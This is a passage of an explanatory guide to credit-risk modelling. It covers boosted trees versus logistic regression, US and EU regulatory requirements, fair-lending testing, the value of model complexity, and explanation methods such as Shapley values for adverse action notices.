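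Extreme inputs affect logistic regression and boosted trees differently. A logistic regression applies the same slope however high the income, so a mistyped income of $2 million can make an applicant look far safer than they are. Boosted trees treat all incomes above their highest split point alike, which distorts the score less but means the model cannot distinguish between incomes above that point.

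With boosted trees, unlike a scorecard, the team also has to retrain the model and count how many decisions change. Developers commonly train each tree on a random part of the data, so training the same model twice gives slightly different results. Suppose the AUC moves only from 0.770 to 0.769 when the bank retrains the model, but 3% of applicants fall on the other side of the approval line. Then 3,000 people a quarter get a different answer because of a random number, and the AUC doesn't show this.

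### The development record

SR 11-7, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, calls for enough documentation for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand it. The Federal Reserve's cover letter uses nearly the same words. The guidance is often described as requiring enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the model, which is a stricter standard.

The two standards call for different documents, and a folder of working code can meet the first without meeting the second. To rebuild the boosted trees exactly, an outsider would need the data, the code, the software versions and the random seed, but no knowledge of lending. To understand the model, they would need to know why the bank chose 12 months as the period for default, why it left out staff loans, and that the model is weak on short credit histories.

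The 2011 text also noted that developers who know a model well may not see the point of documenting it. Banks were therefore to give developers incentives to write documentation, and to make them responsible for it during development rather than afterwards. Business managers were to record what led them to choose a model.

The passage on documentation in SR 26-2 is two sentences long. The Federal Reserve and OCC say that adequate documentation helps, for example, to keep operations going and to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The passage no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model or incentives to document it. But developers still need to keep a record, because the passage on validation says that validators are to assess and document the design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and selection of data, and to look at the quality and extent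 of the evidence from development.

Teams documenting a machine-learning model most easily lose the record of failed variants. A validator who wants to repeat the calculation about luck needs to know that the team tried 200 variants, as well as which one it chose. Software can log every run automatically, which takes little effort if the team sets it up at the start. Reconstructing the record later is close to impossible, and the team would be tempted to report 20 variants instead of 200.

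### Testing for discrimination in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Treating an applicant worse because of one of these is disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral-looking rule to everyone and the rule harms one group more than others.

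For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, covered both. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that, under the old official commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal even if nobody intended that effect. A lender could defend the practice if it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. That defence is why lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that predict about as well and leave a smaller gap between groups.

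Machine learning makes the search easier, because the loop has already produced the alternatives. Lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants for their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, which is a form of proxy analysis. Then they compare approval rates. Suppose two of the bank's 200 variants tie at 0.776 on the comparison sample, and the bank sets the approval line so that each approves 60% of applicants:

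| | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 63% | 62% |
| Black applicants approved | 49% | 53% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Under the old test, the bank would have struggled to defend the first variant, since the second meets its business need equally well. If the bank picks the smallest gap out of 200, some of the improvement will again be luck and will vanish on new applicants. It can check the gap on last quarter's applications straight away, because measuring approval rates doesn't require waiting a year for defaults.

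The law behind this search changed in 2026. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing this liability from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed. The final rule came out on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), calls it the most significant change since the regulation began.

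Under the new commentary, neutral criteria violate the Act only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The CFPB also deleted a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged over their effects. So the federal regulation no longer exposes the lending bank to liability merely because a less disparate model was available. The bank still can't deliberately use an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Because liability now depends on intention, the table of reasons for including each of the 150 variables could become evidence.

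The CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, and the CFPB reads this Act as having no such wording. The CFPB also worries that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race and sex when they set policy. Opponents replied that intent is hard to prove, particularly in automated credit models. Their point is strong for boosted trees, because a computer picks the combinations of variables and a large gap between groups can appear without anyone intending it. The CFPB answered that neutral policies can still be illegal if they are pretexts for discrimination, that liability for effects could hinder the use of AI to expand credit, and that the choice was Congress's to make.

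A bank that stopped testing now would be taking a risk. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and that law can cover a personal loan for home repairs. Some state laws also allow such claims. The courts may also disagree with the CFPB about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that Act covers disparate impact, but two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

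On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that it was the second such suit. The bank may use its model for years, and the law could change back in that time.

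It is less clear what the bank may do with the results. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy analysis to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Measuring approval rates by group still looks fairly safe. It is harder to say whether the bank may choose the second variant because of its effect on Black applicants, since the CFPB objects to lenders balancing outcomes by race. Supporters of the search would answer that the chosen model applies the same formula to everybody. A bank in this position needs a lawyer's opinion in the development record before it opens the sealed sample, because the opinion may decide which variant it tests.

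### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require more documentation from European lenders, though later than they expected. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A bank that builds such a system for its own use counts as the provider, and must prepare technical documentation before putting the system into service and keep it up to date.

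The bank has to document the system's general logic, the reasons for the main design choices, where the training data came from, and how it selected and cleaned the data. It also has to describe the tests for accuracy, robustness and possible discriminatory effects, and include test logs along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A bank that followed the plan above would already have most of this. Unlike the US guidance, these requirements are legal duties, and the documentation has to let authorities judge whether the system complies.

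*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Many older guides still give the original date.

According to the EU AI Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, banks keep the technical documentation with the records they already hold under EU financial services law, so they do not have to set up a separate archive. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, found "no significant contradictions" between the Act and existing banking and payments law, as reported in Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*.

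EU lawmakers have taken a different approach from the CFPB to testing for discrimination. Under strict conditions, the 2026 regulation lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, where a US lender would have to guess from surnames. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

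The European Union also kept a grace period for systems already in use. If a bank lawfully puts its credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply until it significantly changes the design. This gives lenders a reason to launch the model before the deadline and avoid changing it afterwards. For a machine-learning model, much will depend on whether retraining on newer loans counts as a design change. Retraining with the same variables and settings probably does not, but a bank that reruns its search through 200 variants and picks a different one would find it harder to argue that the design had not significantly changed.

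## Deciding whether a more complex model is justified

The lending bank's boosted trees met the target in its plan, with an AUC of 0.770 on the sealed sample against 0.740 for the old scorecard. But the plan also named a challenger model, a logistic regression refitted on the same recent loans. If the challenger scores 0.752, then 0.012 of the 0.030 gain comes from newer data and a fresh choice of variables, and only 0.018 comes from the trees. The bank has to decide whether a gain of 0.018 justifies a model whose scores nobody can calculate by hand.

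The European Central Bank (ECB) sets the most explicit test for justifying a model's complexity in its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). It expects banks to give reasons for the complexity, avoid "unnecessarily complex modelling approaches", and weigh the complexity against the gain in performance. Banks may also count better risk steering and more efficient decisions as benefits. The ECB sets no numerical threshold, so a bank has to judge whether a gain of 0.018 is enough.

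The ECB added this section to its guide in July 2025 and kept it in the June 2026 edition. According to its press release (ECB, 2025), banks had asked for clarification, and the ECB wanted models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide covers only the internal models that banks use to calculate capital. In June 2024, these models accounted for about 60% of the risk-weighted credit exposure of the banks that the ECB supervises directly.

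Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority makes the same point less forcefully, saying that simpler methods may be better where the gains from machine learning are limited. US supervisors set no such criterion. They expect more rigorous testing of complex models, and a US bank decides for itself whether a complex model is worth the extra work.

### What the ECB expects of a machine-learning model

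The ECB uses "machine learning" for models that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or need a lot of data, and are hard to explain. This explicitly excludes logistic regression but clearly includes boosted trees with 150 variables. The ECB expects more of a bank as the model becomes more complex and machine learning plays a larger role in it, so it expects less of a bank that uses trees only to prepare data or as a challenger model.

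The ECB expects developers to have an economic rationale for each variable in the model and to consult people from the business about it. A European bank in the lending bank's position would have to justify 138 more variables than before. EU law also requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive. Where the link between inputs and output is not straightforward, the bank needs tools (usually Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the variables) that show how much each variable matters across all borrowers and which ones drove a particular rating. The explanations have to be robust, accurate and good enough to act on, and a loan officer may need a different explanation from a board member.

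Developers should identify every setting they tuned and choose its value by how well the model predicts data outside the training sample. They should also document the model well enough for someone else to rebuild it. For boosted trees, that can mean recording the order of the loans in the training file, because the order can change the result.

Banks often use the same loans both to train the model that ranks borrowers and to measure the default rate in each rating grade. This does little harm with a scorecard, but boosted trees partly memorise their training loans, so they sort past defaulters into the bad grades more accurately than they would sort future ones. The best grade might show a default rate of 1.0% on the training loans and 1.6% on new ones, and the bank would then hold too little capital against loans in that grade. The ECB warns about this bias and expects banks to assess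 and deal with it.

The other expectations are mostly about the organisation around the model:

| Area | What the ECB expects |
|---|---|
| Skills | Developers, validators, auditors, users, senior managers and the board understand machine learning well enough to do their own part |
| Validation | Validators challenge the complexity, test other methods, settings and random seeds, and review the explanation tools at least once a year |
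| Audit | Auditors plan a yearly deep dive into models that are highly complex or update themselves |
| Data | Developers explore formats, missing values and possible sources of bias before training |
| Systems and suppliers | The bank can trace and repeat the model's decisions, and its outsourcing rules cover machine learning |
| Use | Policies state what the model is for and where its limits lie; the bank explains any decision to leave it out of its own lending |
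| Stress tests | Results are explainable, plausible and not overly optimistic |

The ECB also looks at how often staff overrule the model. It treats excessive overrides as a strong sign of a problem with the model's design, especially its complexity. If loan officers changed 2% of the old scorecard's ratings and now change 8% of the tree model's, the bank should ask whether the officers know something the model missed or simply don't trust it. The bank can check this by measuring whether the overrides improve the predictions. The ECB expects staff to understand what drove a rating before they change it, which is much harder with 150 variables than with 12.

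A bank that moves from a scorecard to boosted trees would normally also need the ECB's approval for a material change.

### Evidence in place of theory

Validators in the United States still assess whether a model's design makes sense. For a logistic regression, they can use theory. A developer can say in advance that missed payments should raise the estimated risk, then check that the weight has the right sign. No theory predicts that the 212th tree in a boosted model will split on card use and then on time in the job. No boosted model would pass validation if validators required a theoretical reason for each split.

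In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This lets a bank defend a machine-learning model with evidence about its behaviour. The lending bank could compare the trees with the refitted regression on last quarter's 100,000 applications. If each model would approve 60,000 and they agree on 54,000 of those, each would approve 6,000 that the other would reject. Validators can read a sample of those files and judge which model's decisions are better justified.

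Benchmarking can miss problems in data that both models share. If both take income from the same faulty feed, their outputs will agree and both will be wrong. If a variable contains information from after the lending decision, the more flexible model may make better use of it and so perform better in the comparison.

### How much accuracy machine learning adds

Older research favours machine learning fairly clearly. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones, as boosted trees do) gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. In *On the risk-adjusted performance of machine learning models in credit default prediction*, Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbo reviewed studies that use logistic regression as the baseline. They found gains of up to 20%, but the gains varied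 widely and did not rise steadily with complexity.

In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021) tested models on nearly 75,000 loans from one large Spanish bank. They report that XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, beat logistic regression both at ranking borrowers and at estimating probabilities. They varied the sample size and the number of variables to separate the advantage of the method from the advantage of more data, and found that some of the gain came from the method. Deep neural networks, which are more complex still, did not necessarily predict better.

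Recent studies suggest that the gain is more conditional. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, compared boosted trees with logistic regression on 19 public datasets. When they split each dataset at random, the trees averaged 0.785 and the regression 0.725. They then simulated a working lender, which learns whether a loan defaulted only long after making it, by scoring each application with a model trained on the outcomes known at that point. The gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.036, and the trees scored higher on only 11 of the 19 datasets. Among applications scored with fewer than 300 known outcomes, the regression was slightly ahead.

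Even those averages flatter the trees. Three of the 19 datasets are one sample of Polish companies at different forecasting horizons, and the trees won on them by enormous margins. Without those three, the average gap in the published results falls to 0.028 on random splits and 0.008 with delayed outcomes. Neither model was tuned, however, and tuning usually helps boosted trees more than it helps a regression. (The researchers work for a company that sells synthetic data tools for credit risk, but their benchmark did not test its products.)

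The benefit of a more complex model also depends on the default rate. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six datasets while removing defaults step by step. At a default rate of 15%, CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.770 and logistic regression had 0.716. At 0.25%, CatBoost had 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689. A bank whose mortgages rarely default may therefore gain little from boosted trees, even if they would greatly help a bank with the same number of loans and more defaults.

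At Nykredit, a Danish lender, using daily account data improved default predictions more than using a more complex model did. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, built models on borrowers from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024. An ordinary logistic regression with three variables scored 0.8823, and XGBoost with 50 scored 0.8852. Both used month-end figures. A form of logistic regression that used the daily path of each customer's accounts scored 0.8901. Without the daily data, most of the improvement disappeared.

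That result is weaker evidence against machine learning than it looks. The lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant, and XGBoost did not use the daily data. The models also scored existing customers, whose accounts a bank can monitor, so the finding may not apply to new applicants.

| Test | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liashkov and colleagues, random splits | 0.725 | 0.785 | 0.060 |
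| Liashkov and colleagues, delayed outcomes | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.036 |
| Baesens and colleagues, 15% default rate | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.054 |
| Baesens and colleagues, 0.25% default rate | 0.689 | 0.683 | −0.006 |
| Brunholm and colleagues, later borrowers | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.003 |

The lending bank's gain of 0.018 over a refitted regression is well within this range. It comes from later loans and thousands of defaults, so it is better evidence for this bank than any average over public datasets.

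Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate option. The best method in the main comparison by Baesens and colleagues was TabPFN-3, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. TabPFN-3 is a foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables, mostly synthetic, that predicts from a lender's past loans without further training. But it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.27 points, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank could accept TabPFN-3's bias if it only ranks applicants, but in a capital model it would have to correct the bias in a separate step and explain the correction.

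### What the gain is worth

AUC doesn't measure financial value, so the bank has to translate it into defaults. About 5% of the borrowers in its development data defaulted within a year. Suppose conditions have improved since then, and the bank expects 4.0% of borrowers to default within a year if it keeps the old scorecard.

If the scores of future defaulters and of everyone else followed bell curves of equal width, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.77 would cut the default rate among the approved 60% from 4.0% to about 3.4%. The bank assumes half that drop, to 3.7%, because it knows little about the applicants it used to decline and models tend to do worse in use than in tests. A drop of 0.3 percentage points on 60,000 approvals a quarter would avoid 180 defaults. At a loss of $6,000 each, that would save $1.08 million a quarter, or $4.32 million a year.

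The costs are invented, but the items are realistic. Suppose building and validating the trees costs $900,000 more than the bank would have spent on the old scorecard, or $300,000 a year over three years. Monitoring, explaining refusals and maintaining feeds for 138 more variables add another $900,000 a year. Refitting the regression costs $200,000 a year in total.

| Per year | Refitted regression | Boosted trees |
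|---|---|---|
| AUC on the sealed sample | 0.752 | 0.770 |
| Expected default rate | 3.88% | 3.70% |
| Defaults avoided | 288 | 720 |
| Losses avoided | $1.73 million | $4.32 million |
| Added cost | $0.20 million | $1.20 million |
| Net gain over the old scorecard | $1.53 million | $3.12 million |

The trees are worth about $1.6 million a year more than the regression, rather than the $3.1 million that a comparison with the old scorecard suggests. A development team that wants its model approved will prefer the larger figure. The result is also sensitive to the size of the trees' advantage. If their true advantage over the regression were 0.009 instead of 0.018, they would avoid an extra $1.3 million of losses for an extra $1.0 million of costs, and the bank might reasonably decide not to use them.

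Smaller lenders may not approve enough loans to justify the trees. Choosing them over the regression saves the bank $10.80 per approved loan (0.18% of $6,000), but most of the extra cost is fixed, so the trees break even at about 93,000 approvals a year. A lender with 60,000 approvals a year should refit its regression instead, even though the trees would be just as accurate for it as for the larger bank.

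For capital models, the sums can be much larger. Alonso and Carbó estimated that using XGBoost instead of a penalised logistic regression would lower the Spanish bank's capital requirement on the loans by 12.4% to 17%, depending on the type of loan. They trained both models on about 60,000 loans and sorted the other 15,000 into grades. Each grade has to contain borrowers of similar risk and differ in risk from the other grades. XGBoost supported eight such grades, compared with six for the regression.

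The saving comes largely from the capital formula, under which required capital rises with the probability of default, but more and more slowly. Take two equal groups of consumer loans, one with a default probability of 1% and the other with 3%, and assume the bank loses half of any loan that defaults. Under the international formula for such loans, the bank needs about $4.07 of capital per $100 for the safer group and $5.58 for the riskier one, an average of $4.82. A model that can't distinguish the groups assigns every loan a 2% probability, and the requirement is $5.15. A model that separates them cuts the requirement by about 6%, although the borrowers and their expected losses are the same.

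The prospect of a lower capital requirement gives banks a motive for complexity unrelated to making better loans, so supervisors have good reason to ask whether a model's extra grades reflect real differences in risk. If they do, the rules are meant to allow the lower requirement, but if the model has fitted noise, the bank holds too little capital.

Alonso and Carbó also tried to quantify risk. In their framework, experts rank each method from 1 to 6 on 13 factors, such as stability, interpretability and bias, and a supervisor then weights the factors according to the model's use. XGBoost got a risk score of 1.85 for capital models and 2.80 for pricing loans, where interpretability and bias count for more. XGBoost and random forests, another method that combines many trees, offered the best balance of accuracy and risk. The exact scores deserve little weight because the ranks were the researchers'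 own judgement. The framework is more useful for its idea that a method can be worth its risk for one purpose and not for another.

### Models in between

The bank can build a compromise between a 12-line scorecard and unrestricted trees, but it has to do so before it opens the sealed sample.

The easiest compromise is to keep the trees and add monotonic constraints. For example, the developers can specify that the estimated risk must never fall as missed payments rise, if everything else stays the same. While the program builds each tree, it rejects any split that would break this rule. Without the constraint, a quirk in the data could lead the model to rate an applicant with three missed payments as safer than an otherwise identical applicant with two, and the bank would struggle to justify those ratings to either applicant.

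Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested the effect of monotonicity constraints on five public datasets with three boosting programs. The constraints lowered the AUC by between 0 and 2.9%. On the two largest datasets, which had more than 100,000 training loans each, the AUC fell by at most 0.2%. For the lending bank, a 0.2% fall would take the AUC from 0.770 to about 0.768. The loss was larger on a smaller set of Polish company accounts, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 variables. The AUC fell by 2.4% on average, and the Brier score, the usual measure of error in the probabilities, got 12.9% worse. A bank should therefore constrain the variables whose direction is beyond dispute and leave the others free, as Koklev did with ambiguous ones. Constraints make the model's predictions move in the expected direction as those variables change, but its score still can't be added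 up by hand.

An additive model goes further. It keeps the form of the scorecard and replaces each straight line with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f12(x12)

Each f depends on one variable, so the bank can plot it and see how risk changes with, say, income. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a popular version called the explainable boosting machine. The program fits a small tree on one variable to the remaining errors, then does the same with the next, cycling through all the variables many times. It can also add terms for pairs of variables, such as card use and time in the job. The paper cites a 2023 test where this method did about as well as XGBoost.

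Additive models are easy to read only while they are small. With 150 variables, the bank would have 150 charts and 11,175 possible pairs of variables to choose from. It is also unclear whether the ECB would class such a model as machine learning. The program builds it from many trees, but the ECB's description of machine learning includes limited explainability, so a bank could argue that a model it can plot in full doesn't fit.

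The third route is to let machine learning find variables for a scorecard. Suppose the boosted trees show that card use above 80% is a much worse sign in people with less than a year in their job. The developers can turn that combination into a yes-or-no variable and give it points like any other. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes penalised logistic tree regression, which automates this by taking such combinations from small trees and feeding them into a logistic regression that drops or shrinks the weak ones. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses boosting to produce the points table itself. In its tests on classification tasks, the tables had 60% fewer rules on average than those of an existing scorecard tool, with competitive accuracy.

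The lending bank might recover half of the trees' advantage this way and keep a scorecard that a loan officer can add up. The combinations still need testing on fresh loans.

### Does the test keep out useful models?

The figures on where banks use machine learning are old. A 2019 industry survey of 60 institutions, summarised by Alonso and Carbo, found that 37% had machine-learning models fully in use for credit scoring. Use in capital calculations had dropped from 20% in 2018 to 10% in 2019. The European Banking Authority found a similar share in Europe, close to 10%, in 2020. Both surveys predate the ECB's machine-learning section, and practice may have changed considerably since, but Brunholm and colleagues still called logistic regression the industry standard in October 2026.

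Critics of the supervisors can cite the reason institutions gave in 2019, that "regulatory models have to be simple". If that was the real reason, banks were giving up accuracy, and perhaps capital savings like those in the Spanish study, because they expected trouble with approval. Banks can't easily plan around an unwritten preference for simplicity, and the ECB's written version is still vague about how much gain is enough. A bank could spend a year on a model and learn only at the end that its supervisor finds the gain too small. The extra work also falls hardest on lenders with few loans, as the break-even calculation showed.

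However, much of the gain from complex models in published comparisons disappears under realistic conditions. It shrinks when outcomes arrive late, when defaults are rare, and when the simple model is also newly built. A rule that makes the bank compare its tree-based model with the best simple model it can build will expose many of these cases, which a sensible bank would want to find even without the rule. The ECB's test also lets banks count benefits other than accuracy, and it doesn't forbid any method.

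The claim that the rules exclude complex models looks weak for lending decisions in the United States. SR 26-2 lets a bank justify a model with evidence instead of theory, and in the worked example the financial gain from the trees is more than three times the cost of validating them. The claim is more plausible for European capital models. The drop in use between 2018 and 2019 fits it, although a single survey can't show whether banks abandoned good models or poor ones. Constrained trees would be a fair test of the new section in the ECB's guide, since they keep nearly all of the accuracy on large portfolios and remove the results that are hardest to defend. If the ECB regularly approves them, the guide adds little more than paperwork for banks, but the section is less than a year and a half old.

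## Explaining a complex model to validators and declined applicants

If the lending bank adopts the boosted trees, it has to explain the model to two audiences. Validators want to know how the model behaves across all applicants, for example whether the estimated risk rises with card use, and which of the 150 variables matter most. A declined applicant wants to know why the bank refused one particular loan, and US law gives them a right to the main reasons. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call these global and local explanations in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. A bank that can give one kind of explanation can't necessarily give the other, because a variable can matter a great deal on average and have nothing to do with why the bank declined a given person.

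### What a lender must tell a declined applicant

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that covers refusals, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender declines, the written notice must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

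The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

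That last point makes the duty easier to meet than it sounds. The bank can list card use and time in the job without explaining that heavy card use is a worse sign in people new to their jobs. But it does have to list the right factors, and with boosted trees it needs a separate tool to find them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind any credit score they used, but under the CFPB commentary, this list does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's requirement to give reasons for declining an applicant. If the model refers a borderline applicant to a loan officer, who then declines the loan, the reasons have to come from both the model and the officer's review.

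*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes the legislative history on why Congress wanted lenders to give reasons. Lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can learn what to improve. Inaccurate reasons defeat both purposes. An applicant who is told that card use was the problem may spend a year paying off cards, only for the bank to decline them again because of something else.

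The CFPB used to have guidance on how lenders should explain credit denials based on complex algorithms. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) required lenders to give precise reasons even if their model was so opaque that they could not identify the reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons were not specific and accurate.

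Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which covered 67 documents. It said that it was reducing its enforcement and would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it does not appear to have reissued either circular since.

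Descriptions of US law that still cite the circulars are therefore out of date, but their conclusion mostly holds because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes in the 2026 rewrite, and none of them concerns adverse action notices. The federal bureau is now less active, but lenders still have no exception for black-box models.

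Colorado will go further than the federal rules from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors. For the boosted trees, "all the data" could mean 150 entries, compared with four reasons in a federal notice. The longer list is better for finding a mistake in one's income, but almost no help in finding out which entries mattered.

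### Tools for describing the whole model

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average estimate changes with one variable. To draw one for card use, the bank takes a sample of applicants, sets everyone's card use to 10% while leaving the rest of their data alone, and averages the model's estimates. It repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on:

PD(c) = [f(c, z1) + f(c, z2) + … + f(c, zN)] / N

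Here f is the model's estimate, c is the chosen level of card use, and z1 to zN are the other facts about each of the N applicants. A validator can see at once whether the curve slopes the wrong way. But the curve is an average, so it is flat if heavy card use raises the estimate for half the applicants and lowers it by as much for the other half. The usual remedy is an individual conditional expectation plot, which has a separate line for each applicant.

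Validators can also measure a variable's importance by shuffling it. For example, they can reassign the applicants' card use figures at random and score everyone again. If the AUC falls from 0.770 to 0.755, card use has a permutation importance of 0.015. This describes the model's accuracy rather than any applicant's score.

### Tools for explaining one decision

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") approximates the complex model near one applicant. It makes several thousand slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, gets the boosted trees' estimate for each copy, and fits a simple regression to those estimates, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. A second run can produce different coefficients if it uses different copies or a different definition of "close". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list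 this kind of instability among the main limitations of explanation tools. It is awkward for a lender because an applicant who asks twice should get the same reasons.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the "players" are the variables, and the "winnings" are the gap between the applicant's estimate and the average for some reference group. Start from that average and reveal the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how far each one moves the estimate. The size of each move depends on the order, so a variable's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders:

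φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that excludes variable j. There are n variables in total, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the model's average estimate when the values of the variables in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that estimate when j's value is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n variables in which exactly the variables in S come before j.

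A model with only two variables, card use and time in the job, can show how Shapley values are calculated. Its average estimate, in log-odds of default, is −2.7, a probability of 6.3%. With an applicant's card use alone the estimate is −2.3, with their time in the job alone it is −2.5, and with both it is −1.5, or 18%. Card use adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. Time in the job adds 0.2 or 0.8, so its value is 0.5. The two values add up to 1.2, the full gap between the average estimate and the applicant's.

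With 150 variables, the formula requires a calculation for about 7 × 10^44 sets for each variable. SHAP, the usual method for applying Shapley values to machine learning, avoids most of these calculations by sampling sets or, for boosted trees, by using the structure of the trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which UK financial firms used SHAP and feature importance more than any other explanation methods. Validators can also use SHAP, by averaging the size of each variable's SHAP values over many applicants.

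### From Shapley values to reasons on a notice

The bank picks a reference group, ranks the variables that raised the applicant's estimated risk relative to that group, and puts the top few into words. The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for scorecards. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. If the scorecard has no interaction terms, these differences equal the Shapley values for the corresponding reference group, with the sign reversed because more points mean lower risk.

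Suppose the bank declines anyone with an estimated default probability above 8%. For an applicant at 18%, the full model's contributions might look like this, in log-odds:

| Variable | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people just approved |
|---|---|---|
| Card use (92% of limits) | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| Time in job (5 months) | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Missed payments (one) | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Recent credit applications (six) | +0.20 | +0.25 |
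| Size of loan relative to income | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Income | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| The other 144 variables together | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Total | +1.20 | +1.00 |

If the bank compares a declined applicant with all applicants, the four reasons for the decline are card use, time in the job, missed payments and recent credit applications. If it compares them with people it only just approved, loan size replaces missed payments, because many of those people have also missed a payment. The choice of comparison group matters to the applicant, who could ask for a smaller loan next week. The bank should choose the group once and record why, rather than pick whichever list looks better in each case.

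The commentary may not cover boosted trees, because its two methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of boosted trees. It allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar". Shapley values are the obvious extension, but the commentary does not mention them, so the bank's lawyers would have to argue that they qualify.

### When two variables carry the same information

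Suppose a bank gets each applicant's card use from two sources, a credit bureau and its own data feed, and the two figures always match. The model uses only the bureau's figure. For one declined applicant, heavy card use raises the log-odds by 0.8, and a short time in the job adds 0.5. How much of the 0.8 should be attributed to the data feed?

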